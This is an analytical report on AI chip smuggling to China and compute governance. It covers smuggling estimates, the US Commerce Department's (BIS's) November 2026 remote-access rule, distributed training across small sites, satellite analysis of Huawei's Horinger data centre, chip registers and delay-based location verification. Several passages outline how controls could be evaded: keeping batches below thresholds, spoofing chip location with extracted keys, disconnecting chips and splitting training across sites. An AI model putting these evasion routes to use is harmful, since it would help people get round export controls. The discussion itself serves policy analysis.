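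The method requires matching three sets of records: the designer's list of chips, the server maker's list of which chips went into which machine, and the readings from each site. Without a mandatory register, BIS would have to collect these from dozens of companies, some of the most important of which are abroad. An unaudited chip also looks the same in these records as a smuggled one, so the search narrows only as fast as auditors visit data centres.

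### Estimates of the number smuggled into China

Public estimates cannot use serial numbers. They start from reported cases and use a model to guess how many others there were.

The best-known estimate is in Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in June 2025. It puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled that year if there was a concerted smuggling effort.

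Their model has two routes. In the first, the authors assume that 38 to 150 small vendors buy through shell companies, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, they assume that one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. They give a 75% chance that only the first route was in use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. They then run the model many times with randomly drawn values.

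The first route does most of the work, and its weakest assumption is how much each vendor sells. With 70 vendors:

70 × 17 × 12 ≈ 14,000 chips a year

70 × 1,000 × 12 = 840,000 chips a year

The estimate varies by a factor of nearly 60 even with the number of vendors held constant. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that journalists are also more likely to hear about a vendor's biggest order than its ordinary ones.

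Epoch's estimate of April 2026 covers more time and uses more evidence. It gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the central 660,000, which is about 466,000 actual chips. Epoch approached the figure from both ends of the smuggling route:

- **Chips leaving the legal market.** Epoch listed 12 alleged cases, with about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents between them. It reduced this for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for cases that nobody had detected. The median was about 530,000.
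- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by their likely sales, much as CNAS had done, and added an allowance for chips that bypass such vendors. The median was about 700,000.

Epoch averaged the two figures, giving the first more weight, because the same chips should appear on both sides and adding the figures would have counted every chip twice. The combined median is closer to the higher figure because both distributions have a long upper tail.

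The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Dividing the unadjusted 282,000 H100-equivalents by 10% gives 2.8 million, and by 80% about 350,000.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 in the case list, or 89%. Prosecutors have charged people in the Super Micro case, but the Megaspeed case rests on 50,000 chips that Nvidia now says it has largely found. To allow for that uncertainty, Epoch let the number diverted from Megaspeed range from zero to 50,000. Even so, at a detection rate of 25%, each chip that turns out not to have been smuggled lowers the diversion estimate by four.

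| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Sales per vendor |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, as Epoch reports it | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The CNAS figure for 2024, on which it builds |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Share of smuggling detected |

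The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took part of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. If CNAS was badly wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

Units have also caused confusion. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 "advanced AI chips" were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This looks like Zakaria's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents, mislabeled as a count of chips. Epoch estimates that this equals about 378,000 physical chips.

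In September 2026, Juniewicz reported for Epoch, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This mirror comparison suggests that someone did declare the servers on arrival. At $281,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 91,000 H100s. This figure is a valuable check on the other estimates because it does not depend on a guess about detection. But ordinary servers, or differences in how the two countries record origin, could explain part of the gap. Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, and trade totals alone cannot show much more than that.

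Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Sales under the new licences have added little so far. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed them in December 2025.

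### Evidence from inside China

The most specific Chinese evidence comes from public tenders, because state universities publish what they buy. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. That is about $30,000 per chip, a plausible price for a high-end chip. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that had no credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

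*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), published in November, also describes purchases by universities under restrictions. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* names Tsinghua University as one that obtained restricted chips.

Tenders are good evidence that restricted chips are available in China, but a poor guide to how many there are. C4ADS counted only the chips named in about six months of documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. Private companies, which probably buy far more, do not publish tenders. The model and date also matter, because a university could have bought an A100 that entered China legally before October 2022.

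C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, described a September investigation that put sales to China in the billions of dollars. Both findings can be right, because a search of public documents finds only the deals that someone described accurately in them.

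Resale offers are easier to find and much harder to trust. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing:

(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) ≈ 98,000 chips

The sum includes sellers who did not mention their stock, on the assumption that they had as much as those who did. Some listings were probably fake, and several brokers could have been offering the same servers. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

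Chips that enter China may also leave it. WireScreen identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of the companies says it gets the chips from Malaysia. A count of chips that entered China would still include any later resold to Russia.

Company documents can identify both the owner and the user of the chips. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, a subsidiary of a company that sells alcohol online sold restricted Nvidia servers to a firm that distributes drones. That firm rents them out in China to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, which disputes the filings. If they are accurate, an investigator can ask three companies about serial numbers, more than a tender or an advertisement usually identifies.

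*Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of the chips in Chinese models. Such traces would be evidence that a company used the chips, but not that the chips entered China, because the company could have rented them in Malaysia.

### Why prosecutions undercount

The Departments of Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants and six investigations, involving an alleged "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. At $281,000 for an eight-chip server, each billion dollars would buy about 28,000 H100s.

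If the allegations are true, the chips in these cases are a lower bound on the number smuggled, because prosecutors can charge only people they have identified, with evidence they can use in court, and some cases remain secret during the investigation. Until courts rule, however, that bound is uncertain. Epoch says its own list of allegations is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Guilty pleas give the firmest figures, which are much smaller. Based on the Hao Global plea deal, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s that reached China.

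It is tempting to scale up from the known cases, but investigators don't find cases at random. In this invented example, they are much better at finding large schemes than small ones:

| | Large schemes | Small schemes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of schemes | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Chips in each | 20,000 | 100 | |
| Chips smuggled | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 2% | |
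| Schemes detected | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Chips in detected schemes | 100,000 | 2,000 | 102,000 |

The 25 detected schemes average 4,080 chips. An analyst who knew that there were 1,010 schemes and assumed that they all averaged this size would estimate 4.1 million chips, nearly 14 times the true number. An analyst who knew that investigators detect half of the large schemes and assumed that they also detect half of all smuggled chips would estimate 204,000, about a third too low. The correct rate here is 34%, the share of smuggled chips that belong to detected schemes, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing the total number of smuggled chips.

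The bias could also run the other way, if the largest smugglers are the best at hiding. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that people underestimate what smugglers can do by combining several tactics, so evasion is probably more common than they suspect. A scheme that uses a real cloud company, genuine leases and a few thousand working servers as cover might never appear on Epoch's list.

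The delay before charges also distorts the count. In the Super Micro case, the public indictment came nearly a year after the alleged shipments of spring 2025. A count of prosecutions at the end of 2026 therefore mostly reflects smuggling in 2024 and 2025, and a fall in new cases next year could result from less smuggling, slower investigations or smugglers who have learned from the indictments.

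## Telling whether the chips form a training cluster

A regulator who knew where every chip had gone would still have to work out which chips can train a model together. Training a large model takes working chips with very fast links between them, and delivery records don't show whether chips are running or how they are connected. A thousand H100s sent to one address in Johor may stay in boxes for months, be moved to three smaller sites, or run as 125 separate servers that the operator rents out one at a time.

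An analyst can just as easily mistake one cluster for several small purchases. Ten companies that each buy 12 servers look like ten small customers, even if they rent space in the same building or one firm in Shanghai uses all 120 machines. Conversely, one company's chips may be spread across several sites. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 chips would make a very large cluster if they were all in one place, but they probably weren't, because Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators to look for them.

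### From deliveries to a possible cluster

Take an invented list of four deliveries to Malaysia:

| Buyer | Delivery address | Order | Chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lot 12, Johor | 40 H100 servers | 320 | 5.1 million |
| B | Lot 12A, Johor | 30 H100 servers | 240 | 3.8 million |
| C | Freight warehouse, Kuala Lumpur airport | 30 B200 servers | 240 | 8.6 million |
| D | Data centre, Kuala Lumpur | 60 H100 servers | 480 | 7.6 million |

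The analyst begins with the addresses. Lots 12 and 12A are two entrances to one building, so that building received 70 servers totaling 8.9 million TPP. Different tenants' machines may share only the building's cooling, so treating the building as one cluster is a likely error. Buyer C's address is a freight warehouse, which cannot run servers, so it doesn't help locate a cluster.

Company registers then show that buyers A, C and D have the same Singaporean parent, which owns chips totalling 21.3 million TPP. But a nominee shareholder can hide a common owner from the register, and businesses with the same parent may run their chips separately. The allegations in the Super Micro case suggest that payments are a useful check on ownership records.

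The TPP figures are accurate only if the chip models are identified correctly. If Buyer C's invoice lists only "30 AI servers" and the analyst assumes they contain H100s, the buyer's estimated total falls from 8.6 million to 3.8 million. Adding figures for different chips can also overstate their combined performance, since the faster ones may have to wait for the slower ones.

The building's power supply can show whether Buyer C's servers could have joined the others in Johor. The 70 H100 servers draw about 700 kilowatts and the 30 B200 servers another 420. With a third more for cooling and other losses, they would need about 1.5 megawatts. If the building's supply contract is capped at 1.2 megawatts, the B200s are probably somewhere else. A 5-megawatt contract would be much weaker evidence that they are there, because other tenants may use the rest and operators often reserve power long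 before they need it. Meter readings are better evidence than the contract, although a single meter for the whole building doesn't show how much each tenant uses.

Networking orders come closest to showing that someone is building a cluster. An H100 server for large-scale training usually has eight network ports, each running at 400 gigabits per second, so 70 servers have 560. With common 64-port switches, a full-speed network needs two layers. Each switch in the lower layer connects 32 server ports and sends 32 links up to the second layer:

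560 ÷ 32 = 17.5, so 18 lower switches

(18 × 32) ÷ 64 = 9 upper switches

An order for about 27 fast switches and more than a thousand cables would suggest that the servers are meant to work together. A company renting out single servers could use a few cheaper switches. But buyers A and B would also need 27 switches if they built separate networks, 15 for A and 12 for B. Only a site plan or a visit would show whether cables connect A's servers to B's.

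The analyst may also fail to find the switch order, because the switches can come from another supplier and customs services record them under a broad code for communications equipment. Nvidia's 72-chip racks already contain a very fast internal network, so a small cluster of racks needs few extra switches. Even if the analyst finds an order, the company may want a fast network to run a large model for customers rather than to train one.

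Cooling orders help mainly with the newest racks, which need liquid cooling. An analyst can use an order for pumps and pipework for 2 megawatts to estimate what the operator expects to install, but the chips may never arrive.

Finally, the analyst has to identify the user from contracts, payments and access logs. If the account holder is a reseller, the real user appears only in the reseller's records. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters of H200-class chips to China must now give BIS a list of intended remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia or five other countries. The list covers only expected users, and it does not cover chips that arrived in Malaysia without a licence.

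Small doubts about each finding add up. If the analyst is 90% sure about each of the address, owner, power, network and user, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

### The control on remote access

Until November 2026, identifying a Chinese user would often have made no legal difference. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network. A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could have sold that company without a licence. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling such access. Under the old advice, that alone would not obviously have been an offence,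 although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

The rule's user test, in section 744.24, applies when a data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or the other listed places, and the company moving the chips has "knowledge" of this when it moves them. Under this test, BIS decides licence applications case by case.

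Under BIS's regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly likely, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. A server maker that has read about its customer's contract with the Shanghai firm has knowledge, but one that asked sensible questions and was told convincing lies probably does not. The test therefore depends on the same customer checks that allegedly failed in the Super Micro case.

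The control covers the usual AI chip categories, but not high-bandwidth memory on its own. It also applies to American chips inside foreign-made machines. Many US export rules exempt foreign products whose American content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot use that exemption here.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also applies the control to changes of use. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after installing its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. The operator may be the only party that knows the use has changed.

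Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Without a licence, the Johor operator would have to cut the number of H100s it rents to the Shanghai firm from 2,000 to 757.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. ByteDance, for example, does both. An inspector would need detailed records of the jobs run on each machine, and a contract for "recommendation services" would not be enough.

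The threshold applies to the computing power a data centre supplies to these customers, not to its total size. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company and stay below it, while a site with 800 could exceed it by renting them all to that company. Three unrelated Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each would pass the threshold only if BIS added their chips together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would add them up.

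TPP also measures speed and does not account for how long the chips are used. A customer that rents 7,000 H100s for a week is far above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year is below it despite getting more than five times as much computation.

### Linked data centres

BIS can add up the computing power of several sites if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If two sites supply a Chinese company with 500 H100s each, each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the control applies.

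Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for comment, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm does not set out a case against aggregation, but one objection is that the rule might treat sites as linked even if the connection between them is far too slow for ordinary training. Cloud companies routinely share work and copy data between sites so that a power cut at one does not stop the service. An operator with several small sites could therefore need a licence because of how it makes backups.

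BIS has a good reason to count an operator's chips across buildings, because otherwise the operator could divide 2,000 H100s among three buildings and stay below the threshold in each. A test based on connection speed would spare more of the ordinary cloud companies, but it would miss training that uses methods that work over slow connections.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries are asking companies about the rule's effect on business. The ministries also said they "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. In Washington, formal comments go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which may have limited freedom to change the rule. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

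### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

A customer can pass the threshold with far fewer of the newest chips than of H100s:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Equipment | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers | 1 megawatt |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 eight-chip servers | 0.6 megawatts |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 | Three 72-chip racks | 0.4 megawatts |

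Leading clusters are much larger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times as many as Horinger and about 1,500 times the threshold.

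Training times make the difference clearer. If 758 H100s run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they perform:

758 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^17 operations per second

Training the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the latter from Meta, took 3.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations respectively, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A cluster of 758 H100s could do the DeepSeek run in about 64 days and the Llama run in about two years. Colossus 2 could in theory do the Llama run in 12 hours.

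A customer just below the threshold therefore could not compete with the leading developers on computing power alone, but it could still train a useful model, or adapt and run someone else's. BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, which makes a fairly low threshold easier to justify.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer may not need a single cluster. Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that advocates strict limits on AI development, examined how far a developer could get with small sites and ordinary internet connections.

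In standard training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast links. The methods Rahman studied belong to a family called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). In the basic version, each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. After a set number of steps, the sites exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average them and continue from the result. Synchronising every 19 steps, for example, cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of 19, and compression can make each message about 150 times smaller.

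Rahman made the conditions difficult. No site could have more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit above which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration. The connections ran at 100 megabits per second, about 4,000 times slower than the links in a modern data centre, and training could last up to 740 days. Rahman's simulator then estimates how much of the work is useful:

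Useful operations = operations performed × η

Quality-adjusted operations = useful operations × χ

The factor η, between 0 and 1, combines several losses. In these scenarios, infrequent synchronisation wastes 2% to 10% of the computation and compression wastes about 1%. Most of the loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned different things, which can leave 15% to 90% of the useful work intact. The factor χ reflects the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient.

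| Useful operations | Why the level matters | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | Safety duties in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Same as Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | Transparency duties in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

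A developer could therefore cross the lower legal thresholds quite cheaply without owning anything that looks like a large cluster. The 34 sites in the second row have 544 chips in total, or about 8.6 million TPP. They would not reach BIS's threshold even if BIS counted them as one site.

The developer would do much worse at the top of the table, where the 4,706 sites contain about 75,000 H100s. A single cluster of about 2,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in the same 740 days. The model would also be worse than its operation count implies, because an efficient central training run could match its quality with about a fifth of the operations. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for models with moderate extra training, which need less computing power to run, but this model would have 51 times the efficient ratio of data to model size.

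Rahman's conclusion that scattered sites could match current leading models is thus weaker than the conclusion that they could cross legal thresholds. It also rests on a long extrapolation. The largest published training run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than 10^26. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then applied them to up to 250 times as many.

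Rahman makes other assumptions that favour the developer: an unlimited supply of good, fresh training data, sites that all finish each round together, and an operation that stays undiscovered for up to two years. Rahman argues that known techniques can handle late or broken machines, and that even six months would be enough to exceed the relevant thresholds by a wide margin. Some results have also been better than the simulator's original settings. Covenant-72B, for example, compressed its messages by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality, compared with the simulator's original factor of 16.

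Distributed training makes sites harder to find, but developers have to buy more chips. Rahman estimates that it costs about three times as much for 10^25 operations, and the figures above imply nearly 40 times as many chips for 10^26. A good chip count should reveal purchases on that scale. Rahman therefore prefers chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to monitoring internet traffic, most of which is encrypted. Rahman also recommends that registration rules cover memory as well as speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, which TPP does not measure.

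BIS's threshold is about 47 times the 16-chip limit in Rahman's scenario, so it leaves more room to split a training run among sites that stay below it. Rahman's model suggests that, at the current pace of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worthwhile, since a later run on better hardware would overtake it. Performing 10^26 operations in that time takes about 10,700 H100s. Fifteen sites just below BIS's threshold could hold that many chips, but the run would need perhaps 21 to 29 sites if distributing it wasted a third to a half of the work.

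BIS could argue that sites working on one model are linked. But if a different company ran each site, every operator might see only a customer with about 750 chips. The knowledge test would then work poorly unless someone compared the companies' customer lists.

Lawful developers may also spread training over several sites because one site can't get enough power. Rahman cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres, with a combined power capacity of 10 gigawatts, through 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Counting clusters by address would record that system as 23 clusters instead of one.

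### Clusters that export records miss

Domestic sales need no export declaration, so regulators can learn almost nothing from export records about clusters inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and runs many of them in its own data centres, so there may not even be a sale to trace.

Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and companies to report the location and computing power of very large clusters. The initial threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. Both requirements ended with the order. BIS's November 2026 rule does not restore them, because it concerns exports and movements abroad, and it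 is not clear that any other federal measure has. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train models above 10^26 operations, but these requirements apply to models rather than clusters.

Chinese chips in Chinese data centres leave no American export record either. They are a small share of the world's supply. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. But a regulator who looked only at exports of Nvidia and AMD chips would miss one of China's largest AI data centres.

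Cottier and Bye relied mainly on satellite images for their evidence on Horinger. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the power of the equipment inside. AI servers use far more power for their floor space than ordinary servers do, so the method also helped separate AI buildings from the rest. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left them out. The four remaining buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

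The images also gave clues about whether the buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another had coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were moving. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were in operation and expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

Satellite images cannot identify the chips, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that four months pass between a sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 910Cs account for nearly all of the total:

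105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

Power figures can be badly misleading without this step. If the four buildings are about equal, the three in use have about 214 megawatts. An analyst who assumed H100 servers, at 10 kilowatts for eight chips, would estimate about 171,000 H100s, more than twice Cottier and Bye's total. Assuming B200s would give the equivalent of nearly 280,000 H100s. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work, so a large power supply in China may support less computing power than the same supply in Tennessee.

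Even if the estimate assumes the right chips, its 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That range is too wide to give a chip count, but the site is very large at either end. It is less certain that the site is a training cluster. Huawei's documents describe "hypernode" servers there, which it designed mainly for training and running large models, but Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a variety of users. Overhead images can't show how many customers share the chips.

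Satellites are also poor at finding small sites. A few rooms in an ordinary data centre could hold enough H100s to exceed BIS's threshold with no visible change to the roof.

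## Choosing what to add: chip registers, location checks and data-centre reporting

BIS knows most about an AI chip when it ships. That information can then go out of date because the buyer can resell the chip, move it or rent it to a new customer, often without any official record changing. Four additions could help: a register of chips, technical checks on their location, regular reports from data centres, and rewards for people who report smuggling.

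### A register of chips

In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed that companies notify BIS when a large batch of AI hardware changes owner or location and the transaction involves a foreign company or place. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*, the requirement would apply to more than 100 items in category 4A090, and companies would have to report within a month of starting the transaction. BIS would store the reports in a database and use them to look for diversion.

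Since November 2026, BIS has received some of this information through licence applications and monthly reports for Malaysia and four other countries. The register would also cover large sales in other countries and chips that are moved without changing owner.

The threshold should be revised because it is based on the number of items. Category 4A090 covers computers and assemblies, so an item could be a card with one chip, a server with eight or a rack with 72. A batch of 101 H100 servers contains 808 chips, while 101 of the newer racks contain 7,272. A threshold based on total processing performance (TPP) would reflect the difference in computing power between the two batches.

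Smugglers could also keep each batch below 100. The Earthmade transaction that prosecutors describe involved 27 servers, and none of the alleged routes in the Keelung case carried more than 50. Neither case would have required a report unless BIS added up each company's transactions over a longer period, such as a year.

The 125 H100 servers ordered for Johor show how the register would work. Suppose that both parties to a sale have to report it, with serial numbers, and that the threshold applies to each transaction separately:

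| Event | Report to BIS | What the register then shows |
|---|---|---|
| A Taiwanese server maker sells 125 servers to a distributor in Singapore | Yes, from both companies | 125 in Singapore, owned by the distributor |
| The distributor sells them to the Johor operator | Yes, from both companies | 125 in Johor, owned by the operator |
| The operator resells 20 to a firm in Jakarta | No, because 20 is below the threshold | 125 in Johor |
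| The operator scraps five | No, because nobody has bought or moved a large batch | 125 in Johor |

The operator now has 100 servers, so the register overstates its stock by a quarter. To prevent this, BIS could require a report of every change to a registered server, whatever the size of the batch. Scrapping would need its own entry, with the serial numbers and a recycler's confirmation that it destroyed the chips. If one of those serial numbers later appeared in a repair request, BIS would know that someone had kept the chip.

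When only one party reports a sale, BIS can see that a report is missing. If the distributor reports selling 125 servers to the Johor operator and the operator files nothing, BIS can question the operator within weeks. If neither reports the sale, the register will keep showing the distributor as the owner until an auditor visits or the servers are found elsewhere. BIS could make the last registered owner account for missing servers, which would give every seller a reason to report its sales promptly. But BIS would still have little power over a foreign shell company set up for a single deal.

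The paperwork would cost companies little compared with the hardware. At $281,000 per server, the smallest reportable batch of H100 servers is worth about $28 million. BIS would have the larger burden because it would need staff to match the reports and follow up on missing ones.

### How signal delay limits a chip's location

A register contains only what companies report. A location check can test one part of those reports, the chip's address, without a visit.

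Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which sends back a reply that proves its identity. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

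Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

For a 2-millisecond round trip:

200 × 2 ÷ 2 = 200 km

The chip could be much closer than that, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay, but it could hardly be further away. An operator can slow down the reply, but that only makes the chip seem more distant. A smuggler who needs a chip in China to seem close to a server in Singapore would have to speed the signal up. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so someone with a private chain of microwave towers could stretch the limit to 300 km, though few smugglers are likely to build one.

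Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of the Johor chips in 2 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 200 km of the server. The regulator can rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But the area within 200 km includes Singapore, southern Malaysia and several Indonesian islands, so the regulator can't tell which of the three countries the chip is in.

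Location checks need tighter distance limits near China. A 200 km circle around Taipei reaches the Chinese coast, so a landmark server in Taipei would need a faster reply. A reply within one millisecond would be enough, because it would show that the chip is within 100 km.

Using several landmark servers narrows the area further. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Tech Times, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Supporters of mandatory checks estimate lower accuracy, at about 50 miles in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* and a median of about 60 miles in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The estimates are compatible, since CSET's is a best case. All three are precise enough to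 distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but an operator could move chips across Johor without the check detecting it.

The location check depends on the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. If a smuggler extracted the key, a machine in Johor could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Extracting it would be difficult, and the smuggler might have to repeat the process for every chip, but Voltgrid News notes that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

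Most smugglers would probably disconnect the chip from the checking system. BIS would notice only if it had a register of the chips that should be responding to location checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, discusses combining location checks with a central chip register.

Running the servers would be cheap by the industry's standards. Transformer reports that a network would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The top of that range is about the price of three 72-chip racks. IAPS gives a much lower estimate of under $1 million for several years of a software-only scheme.

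Chips may need little work to support location verification. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the chips already have the communication hardware and Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia first offered location checks as an option. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which draws on a Reuters report, describes customer-installed software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

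On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. The free tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That sounds like a lot, but Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired more than 136,000.

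Nvidia's new requirement is hard to judge without more detail. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date or list of models, and did not say what happens to a company that refuses or whether BIS will see the data outside audits. Nvidia also has to decide who counts as a non-US provider. RiCloud AI, for example, is based in San Jose but has a Chinese parent, so it would be exempt if Nvidia goes by address.

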